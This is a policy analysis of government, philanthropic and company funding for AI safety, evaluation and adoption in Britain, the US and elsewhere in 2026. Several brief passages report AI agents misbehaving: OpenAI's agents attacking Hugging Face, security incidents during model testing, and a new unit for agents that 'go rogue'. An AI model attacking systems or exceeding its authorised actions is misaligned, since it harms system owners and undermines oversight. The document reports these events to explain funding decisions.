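ARIA runs a larger programme of its own, Safeguarded AI, with a planned £59 million. Its researchers want to give AI systems mathematical guarantees. Someone would describe a system's surroundings and the limits it must respect, and a computer would check a proof that the system will stay within those limits. Much of this is basic safety research, but the work is closer to deployment safeguards when researchers try to build a working controller for something like a power grid.

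AISI also has a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the fund's subjects include preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Most of that sounds like research on safeguards.

These sums are small compared with the philanthropic grants of 2026. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution is worth about £119 million at the same exchange rate, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding and twice AISI's annual budget.

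### The Budget of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the purposes as testing new AI systems, conducting research and developing technical standards.

The announcement gives no period for the £120 million, although it specifies three years for an economics institute in the same package. If AISI receives the money evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. Over five years, it would get an extra £24 million a year, of which £9 million would only restore its budget to the 2025/26 level. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also mentions another spending review to come, which could change funding for the later years again.

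The table sorts the main AI budget lines by kind of work. Most of the amounts come from the Treasury's announcement. The £40 million figure for a National Agentic Security Unit comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), which draws on the Budget itself. The £60 million figure for the AI Pathfinder Fund comes from *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the trade body for British technology companies.

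| Budget line | £ million | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 120 | Testing service, evaluation science and other research |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Safeguards, broadly defined |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | Safeguards, broadly defined |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | 70 | Safeguards |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Safeguards |
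| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Safeguards |
| Sovereign AI Unit | 140 | Mostly adoption |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | 60 | Adoption |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Adoption |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Economic research |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | Skills for industry |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | Adoption |
| Total | 741 | |

Press reports give other totals for the same package, mainly because they count fewer budget lines. The Treasury's announcement lists £621 million, which fits the "£600m+" that techUK's chief executive quoted at the time. The Pathfinder Fund and another £20 million for Sovereign AI bring the total to £701 million, the basis of techUK's later figure. The remaining £40 million is for the Agentic Security Unit.

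Professional Security also reports £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. This probably includes the combined £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, so adding all three amounts would probably count that £130 million twice. The remaining £24 million might pay for a cyber training centre in Manchester, for which the Treasury gave no amount.

### How much of the security money pays for evaluation

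The government counts the first six lines in the table as AI security, and they total £455 million. Safeguards account for £335 million, or 74%, and AISI for the other 26%. Evaluation science gets only part of AISI's share. If AISI spent a third of its new money on better methods, that would be £40 million, or 9% of the security total.

The term "safeguards" is used broadly here. The NERV Centre will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks. Both protect the public from attackers who have AI, but neither makes AI systems behave better. Both also fund the use of AI, so an analyst could reasonably count part of their cost as adoption funding. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes £25 million for a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies.

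Biosecurity is even further from AI safety. Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures would be worth funding even if language models did not exist. Leaving out both biosecurity lines reduces the security total to £290 million and raises AISI's share to 41%. Critics who argue that Britain neglects evaluation will prefer the 26% figure to the 41% that a minister defending the Budget would use.

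Some funding for AI adoption also supports safeguards. Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, which pays companies to develop solutions for public bodies, will cover AI security, assurance and safe adoption as well as health and care, according to HM Treasury. The scheme's total funding is unclear, as the Treasury announced an additional £60 million while techUK gives £80 million. The unit also supports start-ups through the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which covers subjects from NHS waiting lists to cyber security. The two schemes' funding may overlap.

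Assurance companies, which check AI systems for buyers, might win some of those contracts, but techUK notes that the government's plan for developing third-party assurance has no dedicated funding. AISI tests leading models and the new cyber bodies defend networks, but the package has no dedicated money for checking ordinary deployments. A council that wants to know whether its benefits chatbot works, for example, will have to pay for the check from another budget.

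Most private companies won't get much direct help from the adoption money either. TechUK calculates that the £128 million for local partnerships, the Pathfinder Fund, the prize and the economics institute includes nothing to offset firms' upfront costs of adopting AI. The Pathfinder Fund is for work across government, and the first prize is for solving health problems. Much of this money will help the public sector use AI, which makes the lack of a budget for checking public systems more of a problem.

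### Credits and computing

The AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is putting in. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported this as backing of up to £200 million, which a reader could easily mistake for cash. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, and the lab can't use them to hire virologists.

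Counting the credits as cash would raise the security total from £455 million to £655 million and cut AISI's share from 26% to 18%, even though AISI's funding would stay the same. The credits belong in a separate column marked "up to", because the lab may not use them all.

Nvidia's UK pledge of $250 million of computing is worth about £187 million at $1.34 to the pound, more than the Treasury's new cash for AISI. How much the computing contributes to safety depends on what researchers use it for. They could study whether benchmarks predict behaviour in real use, or they could train more capable models.

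### The reasons ministers gave

The Treasury quoted the Chancellor, John Healey, on workers and the national interest. It also quoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who wanted Britain to stay ahead of cyber and biological threats and rely less on foreign technology. None of the ministers it quoted said that evaluation methods were falling behind. In a BBC interview that LBC reported, Narayan contrasted being passive about AI with actively shaping it for the public's benefit.

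Some official wording comes closer to the argument about evaluation. The Budget warns that risks grow as AI becomes "more capable and widely deployed", and the Treasury wants AISI to use its tests to build a shared scientific understanding. But the Treasury's main case for the security money is economic. It expects better protection to give investors confidence and encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI. Safety spending therefore supports the adoption programme. The *five-step roadmap* similarly presents evaluation as a way to build trust.

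*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, linked the money to that year's security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. It also mentioned the shutdown of websites around the world on 22 October, after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdown temporarily took 32 British government services offline.

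The Treasury announced the package two days after the shutdown, so the PHP flaws came to light too late to explain most of it. Some of the cyber plans are also older than the summer's incidents. In April 2026 the UK government (2026) promised £90 million for cyber resilience over three years. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) dates the first announcement of the Cyber Shield to May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, justified the shield by citing the growing threat from hostile states and AI-powered attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The incidents didn't inspire these projects, though they may have made them easier to fund.

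Lobbying may also have helped AISI. TechUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the Budget, arguing that the institute gives Britain technical expertise and influence abroad. That is a reason to fund a respected institution, and it would apply equally if AISI spent the money running more tests with its existing methods.

The National Agentic Security Unit is the budget line most likely to have been created because of the incidents, since its job is to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. It could also help evaluation science. Researchers have few detailed records of how agents fail outside tests, and a unit with £40 million and access to real cases could supply them if it publishes its findings.

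## How the United States and other governments divide their AI money

In Britain, DSIT oversees and funds AISI. In the United States, a president can tell an agency to work out how to measure AI systems, but only Congress can fund the work, and it does so in a bill that must also fund the FBI and the weather service. As a result, the standards agency NIST has received many AI assignments but little money to carry them out. CAISI, its centre for testing advanced models, received $10 million for 2026.

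### How an assignment gets its money

An executive order or a White House strategy usually sets the task. Congress may then pass a law authorising a sum for it, but the money itself comes from an annual appropriations act. Congress often specifies how the agency should divide the money in an explanatory statement accompanying the act. (American financial years start on 1 October and are named after the year they end in.) The agency then hires staff and signs contracts, and budget tables record the sums it commits as obligations.

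Authorisations can be far larger than appropriations. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July 2026 hearing, reports that a 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion in 2027 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. The president requested $4 billion, less than half of the NSF's 2026 budget of $8.75 billion. Counting the authorisation as funding would therefore wrongly suggest that the budget was about to double.

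NIST had the same problem on a smaller scale. Burtell and Toner (2024) complained in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed* that one policy after another had given the agency new AI work. An executive order of October 2023 set conditions for the AI that federal agencies could buy, and days later the government announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Neither came with new money. NIST had also put off maintenance for years, which left it with leaking buildings and power cuts.

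Burtell and Toner compared buying AI with testing drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of contaminants, with a way to detect each one and an acceptable limit. An agency that wanted "trustworthy" AI had a list of adjectives and links to dozens of tools, but nobody had established when to use each one or what result was good enough. A bad purchase could do a lot of harm. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud, and some of them lost their homes.

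At the time, the Senate had proposed $10 million for the new institute. Burtell and Toner called that a meagre start and compared it with £100 million a year for the British institute, AISI. The British figure was too high, since AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £69 million, but the gap was still large.

### Ten million dollars, three years running

The institute did get its $10 million for 2024. It became CAISI in 2025 and received the same amount in 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation slightly reduced the value of that funding over the three years, while models became much better.

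Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement science in 2026, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST may use up to $10 million of that to expand its work through CAISI, the centre that tests the most advanced models.

The next table shows how these sums fit into NIST's budget. Most of the figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

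| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all accounts | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 |
| NIST, without projects added by members of Congress | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 |
| NIST's AI programme | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| CAISI | 10 | 10 | 27 |

NIST gives CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, not $10 million, perhaps because the congressional money was meant to expand work that NIST already paid for. There are also two figures for 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, told the agency's advisers that CAISI would grow to $28 million. They seem to have added the AI programme's whole $17 million increase to the $11 million, although about $1 million of the increase only covers inflation.

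The gap between UK and US spending depends heavily on which row a critic chooses. At the $1.34 to the pound used earlier, AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 is about $80 million. That is eight times CAISI's budget but less than one and a half times NIST's total AI spending. The comparison with NIST is probably fairer for evaluation science, because NIST's other AI researchers also work on measurement, but the comparison with CAISI is better for tests of the most advanced models.

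The table also doesn't show that NIST obligated only $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI in 2025, or 75%, which suggests that a lack of money isn't its only problem. It planned to obligate $70 million in 2026, using the leftover money as well as the new. NIST's tables don't explain the delay, but hiring may have been one reason. The AI programme had 81 positions in 2025 but only enough staff to fill 67 of them full-time.

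### What CAISI would do with $16 million more

For 2027, the White House asked Congress to add $16 million to CAISI's budget. NIST divides the increase into two parts:

- $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security.
- $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of advanced models, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

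The first part is mostly a testing service. The second may include some evaluation science, so if NIST keeps to these descriptions, at most 31% of the increase would go to better methods. NIST says the money would help it improve its tests and benchmarks for "dynamic and unpredictable real-world environments", which is what Weidinger and colleagues want, but it gives no separate amount for that work.

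NIST's way of measuring success also favours testing. It promises to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 if it gets the increase and four if it doesn't. From 2029 the numbers would be 12 and five a year. The increase would produce 31 extra reports over five years. If the $16 million continued every year, each extra report would cost about $2.6 million, though the money would pay for other work too. CAISI could meet this target even if every report used the same flawed test. A target for methods might measure how often CAISI's results matched what a model did after release.

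CAISI may not be allowed to meet even its current target. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A few weeks earlier, the administration had promised Congress more published assessments in a request for funding.

A second rule could affect how new methods spread. The 2027 request would bar NIST from spending federal money to publish research unless a law required the publication or an agency had approved it in advance. Staff could presumably still post papers where it's free to do so. But outside researchers can't check a test they haven't seen, and an extra approval step makes it easier to hold back an embarrassing result.

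The increase would create 34 positions, including five for AI evaluation scientists, five for AI research scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. The best paid would earn $169,279 a year, far less than AI companies can pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs to attract skilled people for "tours of duty", which suggests that he doesn't expect them to stay long. Short stays may suit testing better than research that takes years.

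Pay and benefits account for about $5 million of the $16 million in the first year, when NIST expects to fill only some of the posts. Another $3 million would go to research contracts. Grants would receive $0.8 million, so very little of the new money would reach university researchers that way.

Under the request, funding for NIST's AI programme outside CAISI would stay at about $46 million after inflation adjustments. NIST also wants to cut fundamental and applied metrology, the general science of precise measurement, by $53 million, or 21%. That cut is three times the proposed increase for AI testing, though most of the metrology work has nothing to do with AI.

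CAISI's aims are also broader than measurement. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Two are explicitly about adoption, so CAISI might find it hard to publish a result showing that a popular American model doesn't work.

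### What CAISI needs besides money

Members of both parties think that CAISI should have more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. That is twice what CAISI received for 2026 but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027.

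Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment with that figure but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. At the July hearing, Obernolte mentioned that week's disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

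In April, 26 organisations asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI. Like most earlier calls for evaluation funding, their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), does not name a sum. The signatories include the software company Workday, the research group FAR.AI and advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Some of the signatories could benefit from better federal standards or research funding.

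Obernolte's $100 million would be more than AISI's £60 million and nearly twice what NIST spent on all its AI work in 2026. The money might be hard to spend quickly, because a centre that had grown tenfold would need hundreds of new staff or very large contracts, and NIST left a quarter of a much smaller AI budget unspent in 2025.

Money would not solve CAISI's lack of influence. Transformer describes the centre as technically strong but sidelined. CAISI reportedly tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government imposed export controls on them, but its findings seem to have had little effect on that decision. AI companies and other federal agencies are not legally required to follow its advice. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

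Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it seems to achieve more. Transformer notes that recent OpenAI and Anthropic safety documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. One explanation is that AISI has more than three times as many staff. Another is that AISI has better access to decision-makers, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Doubling CAISI's budget would help with staffing but do little to improve its access.

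### The budget that CAISI has to compete in

CAISI's money comes from the appropriations bill for commerce, justice and science. The Senate's version for 2027 totals $81.1 billion, and CAISI's $27 million would be about 0.03% of that. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $24.9 billion for NASA, $11.5 billion for the FBI and $6.2 billion for the agency that forecasts the weather.

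The Department of Energy, which runs the largest federal projects on AI for science, is funded through a different bill from CAISI, so if Congress cut a supercomputer there, the savings would not automatically go to AI testing. CAISI competes for money more directly with weather satellites and police grants, which are in the same bill, than with AI deployment.

The president's request is also a poor guide to what Congress will do. For 2026 he requested $832 million for NIST, and Congress provided $1.85 billion. Much of the difference was for local projects, but even without those NIST received 42% more than he requested. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Congress also rejected a proposed 57% cut to the NSF.

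House appropriators have been less generous for 2027. They would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which is slightly less than even the president requested and, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million (14%) below the 2026 level. The appropriators would keep a $175 million programme for small manufacturers that the president wants to abolish, and add $275 million for local projects. If House leaders also want more for CAISI, they will have to take it from a shrinking laboratory budget.

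None of these figures had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress had passed no regular appropriations bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law runs until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published draft bills in November but had not said when it would debate them. If the stopgap continues CAISI's 2026 budget at the same rate, the centre has about $2 million for the ten weeks it covers, and it can't safely hire people based on a budget request.

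### What followed the AI Action Plan

The evaluation section of *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for NIST to publish guidance for federal agencies on evaluating their own AI systems, and for NIST, the Department of Energy, the NSF and other science agencies to support the science of measuring AI. CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned, and the Department of Energy and the NSF are to invest in testbeds for trying AI systems in realistic conditions.

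Two other parts of the plan concern safety. One makes CAISI responsible for evaluating advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The other calls for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the NSF as partners. That would be basic safety research, though the robustness work could also help protect systems in use.

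The plan covers evaluation science, testing and basic research but sets no budget for any of them. Congress gave NIST's AI programme $5 million more in 2026 than in 2025, left CAISI at $10 million, and cut the NSF from $9.06 billion to $8.75 billion. The plan's supporters could reply that Congress had started work on the 2026 budget before the plan appeared. The 2027 request was the administration's first full chance to fund the plan, and NIST cites it in requesting an extra $16 million for CAISI.

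That increase supports some parts of the plan much better than others. National security testing gets $11 million. Guidance for agencies that want to evaluate their own systems has no separate funding, although a benefits office is far more likely to need that guidance than an assessment of a Chinese model. The NSF, one of the agencies that should be developing measurement science, faces a cut of more than half. The administration has asked mainly for money to test the most powerful models, and for much less to research how to test AI well.

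### Basic research under a smaller science budget

The clearest example of a federal programme for basic safety research was the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funded university research on how to guarantee that systems with machine learning, such as autonomous vehicles, stay within safe limits. It had $20 million for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and the government $15 million. The government's share averaged $7.5 million a year, about 1% of the $655 million that the NSF requests for AI in 2027.

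The $655 million covers many kinds of AI research, including work that makes systems more capable, and the NSF doesn't list safety separately, so the figure would be a misleading estimate of safety funding. It is also lower than the NSF's planned AI spending for 2025, so even a field that the administration calls a priority would receive less funding.

DARPA has programmes closer to evaluation. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can do and when it will fail, so it combines evaluation science with basic research. SABER is building a team to find weaknesses in battlefield AI systems by attacking them. This is partly a testing service, but the team also has to develop new methods of attack. Both programmes serve military needs, and civilian agencies may never see some of the results.

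Most of the damage from a smaller NSF would be indirect. In 2024 the NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer science and in mathematics and statistics. Those fields train the people whom Resolution, AISI's Alignment Project and Jacob Tsimerman's new institute want to recruit. A doctoral student in complexity theory may have no interest in AI safety when an NSF grant first funds her work, but be well suited to studying debate five years later.

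The NSF expects that under the president's request it could fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. If researchers submitted the same number of proposals, it would make 61% fewer awards. The NSF's director said in 2021 that it was already funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. With so few awards, reviewers might well avoid strange ideas that will probably fail, the kind of research OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to do.

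Congress will probably cut less deeply. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that House appropriators voted 32 to 28 for a bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut. If the number of awards fell in proportion, about 14% of proposals would be funded.

In its report on the bill, quoted in COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), the House committee also directs the NSF to favour research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing. It encourages more partnerships with companies, to "translate taxpayer-funded discoveries into real-world applications". AI researchers may gain from the priority on national security, but theorists whose work has no application in sight would probably lose from the emphasis on partnerships.

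Meanwhile, the House Science Committee voted 33 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill authorising new AI scholarships and training at the NSF, and it also backed shared computing for AI researchers. Both would be useful for building the field or supporting research. Unless Congress also appropriates money for them, the NSF would have to pay for them out of a smaller budget, perhaps by making fewer research grants.

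Philanthropists could replace what the government spends directly on AI safety, but not the rest of its research funding. A single Coefficient Giving grant, to Resolution, is more than ten times the government's share of the NSF safety programme. But the president's proposed cut to the NSF is $4.8 billion, nearly five times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

### The Genesis Mission

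The administration's largest plans for AI in research are about using it. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is connecting federal supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI models into one system. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

Congress had already provided some of the money in a July 2025 tax and spending law. The Department of Energy got $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons got $115 million for AI in national security work. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, published 26 research challenges and set up a consortium to build scientific models. A much larger pledge followed at the July hearing, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific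 research* (Kovac, 2026).

Most of this is adoption funding, because it helps scientists use AI. The model consortium could also count as capability research. Some of the work will need evaluation, since a physicist has to know whether a model's prediction is reliable before she spends months on an experiment. The $265 million from the 2025 law does not include a separate sum for evaluation.

The $5 billion pledge is 500 times CAISI's $10 million budget for 2026, but that budget is a one-year appropriation, whereas agencies may meet the pledge partly with money they were going to spend anyway. The $265 million is a better comparison because Congress has enacted it. It is nearly five times NIST's whole AI programme for 2026.

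The comparison also depends on what the money replaces. Kratsios discussed the $5 billion at the same hearing where he said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If AI makes researchers much more productive, a smaller budget might produce as much science as before. Fields where AI still adds little would not get that benefit, and someone would have to measure the productivity gain to know whether it had made up for the cut.

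### Canada, Australia, the EU, Singapore and India

Other governments mostly announce a safety institute as a small part of a larger AI strategy, but five have published a figure that can be separated from the total. The sums below are all plans or commitments. They come from Canada's 2024 budget, Australia's 2025 National AI Plan, a 2025 European Commission tender, Singapore's 2022 announcement of its Digital Trust Centre, and the Indian cabinet's 2024 approval of the IndiaAI Mission.

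| Government | Amount | Years | Kind of work | Adoption funding from the same government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | Five, from 2024/25 | Safety research and evaluation science | C$2 billion for computing |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | From 2026 | Testing service and advice to government | A$17 million for centres that advise small firms |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | Tender of 2025 | Tests and tools for checking advanced models | About €1 billion under the Apply AI strategy |
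| Singapore | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research on trust in digital technology, including AI testing | Over S$1 billion in five years for computing, skills and industry |
| India | ₹205 million | Five, from 2024 | Safety tools and research | Most of a ₹104 billion programme |

Canada's AI safety institute gets about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package. Most of the package pays for computing, which both companies and safety researchers can use, so the share for safety could be somewhat higher. India gives about 0.2% of its AI money to "safe and trusted AI" work and 44% to computing. AISI gets 12% of the money for Britain's action plan.

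These percentages are a poor guide to how seriously a government takes evaluation, because computing costs much more than statisticians. But India's ₹205 million is small even in absolute terms. It was worth about $2.5 million when the cabinet approved it, or half a million dollars a year.

The European figure is the least complete. The €9 million pays outside contractors to help the AI Office check advanced models for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons. It leaves out the office's own staff, who enforce the EU's AI law. Their salaries would count as regulation, which falls outside the categories for safety research. Yet a regulator with legal powers may do more to make companies act on a test result than a much larger institute without such powers.

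Singapore's S$50 million, by contrast, includes spending on work unrelated to AI safety, because the government set up the Digital Trust Centre for research on privacy and other digital technologies and made it the country's AI safety institute only in 2024.

Japan, South Korea and China have no row in the table because their institutes are hard to separate from the organisations around them. Japan's draws on several ministries and agencies. South Korea's is part of a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A network of existing universities and laboratories, each with its own budget, represents China abroad on AI safety.

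### A network for measurement

Most of these institutes belong to a network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million at the launch for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images.

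In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The members could still agree on measurement, because a reliable test is useful both to a government that mainly wants to sell AI abroad and to one that fears losing control of it.

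The new name described work that the network was already doing. In its joint testing exercises, several institutes ran the same tests on the same models and compared their results. Physical laboratories routinely make the same kind of comparison by weighing one piece of metal in different countries. If two institutes get different scores, they can look for the cause in the instructions, the software settings or the language of the test. These exercises are evaluation science in the strict sense, and they cost little because each institute uses its own staff.

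The network still seems to have no common budget after its change of name, and each member decides what to contribute from its national allocation. Britain can put far more researchers on a joint exercise than India or Australia could, and the American contribution must come from CAISI's $10 million. An institute with few testers has to choose between testing an upcoming model for its own ministers and repeating another country's test to find out whether the method works.

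## How AI companies divide compute and money

Governments and foundations mostly fund safety work in cash. Inside an AI company, safety work is often limited more by computing time than by money, because the company uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and run safety experiments. A safety team with enough money for salaries can still have to wait for chips before repeating an experiment on the company's newest model.

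Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. That was 55% of revenue and the company's largest expense, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. Customer demand has consistently exceeded what Anthropic could serve.

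Using a chip for safety research therefore costs the company more than the chip's rent. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue in those six months and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. If the next customer paid as much as the average one, moving $1 million of computing from serving customers to safety research would lose the company nearly $7 million in sales. The next customer may well pay less, but the safety team is still competing for chips with a very profitable business.

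### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch also guessed at one item, research computing that OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts and listed as $1 billion for 2024. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the amount. This matters little, since research and development would still have 69% of the total without the adjustment, instead of 74%. Leaving out Microsoft's spending may matter more, because Microsoft pays separately to run OpenAI's models in products such as Copilot.

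By 2025, OpenAI's computing was split roughly equally between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts the company's projected R&D computing at about $9 billion for 2025, nearly twice the 2024 figure, but computing for serving users grew faster.

Anthropic's filing gives firmer numbers than the OpenAI reports, but only for paying customers, who accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's inference figures presumably include people who use ChatGPT for free. To make the two companies more comparable, the Anthropic rows below add Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free access to Claude.

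| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled. Serving became cheaper, which explains part of the difference. The chip shortage probably explains some of the rest, since Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted to pay.

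These shares say little about safety, because the research column combines capability research, safety research and the companies' own use of their models. The cash that companies give to outside researchers is tiny by comparison. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is less than a thousandth of its projected R&D computing for 2025. (The OpenAI Foundation gives much more, but from a separate budget.)

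### The missing safety share

No leading AI company appears to publish regular figures for the share of its computing that goes to safety, or any figure for the share that goes to evaluation. The closest is an estimate that Anthropic released in September 2026. It put safety work at about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of that year (cited in Li Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). Anthropic based the estimate on best-effort labels for what each job was doing.

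If that week was typical, and the 6% applies to all of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributes to training, research and internal use, safety research used about $356 million of computing in six months. That would be slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. The estimate is very rough, because one week is a small sample and some of the $5.93 billion is not research. Even if it is three times too high, one company's safety computing would be worth far more than AISI's whole budget over the same six months.

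Counting published papers is a poor way to estimate how companies divide compute and money. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to answer its question from public data, but one reader objected in the comments that labs publish little of their work on improving frontier language models. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will seem to do mostly safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of other science, which makes its safety share look smaller than a rival's even if both treat their language models the same way.

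### Two proposed quotas

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. A new "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to use it. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

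The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023. Epoch's estimates of OpenAI's capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, show that the company's rapid growth has made the pledged amount a smaller share of its total compute.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity, H100 equivalents | 20% of the 2023 capacity, as a share |
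|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make its promise larger. Even if the base were twice as large, the share would have been only 2.4% by the end of 2025. A quota can keep pace with capability research only if it applies to current compute.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed such a quota in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), with at least a third of AI research and development budgets going to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be almost $2 billion in six months, more than five times the rough estimate for its safety research.

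Some of that gap comes from definitions, since "safety and ethical use" is broader than aligning superintelligence and could reasonably include a company's misuse filters or its work on unfair treatment of users. Neither quota sets anything aside for evaluation science. A company could meet the one-third target with filters and release tests, without doing any alignment theory or checking whether its tests are valid.

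### Why a quota is hard to verify

Outsiders can verify some facts about computing fairly well because chips are physical and countable. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, and that chip monitoring could enforce rules on large training runs. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Monitoring only the large runs would therefore miss most of the computing budget that a safety quota is supposed to divide.

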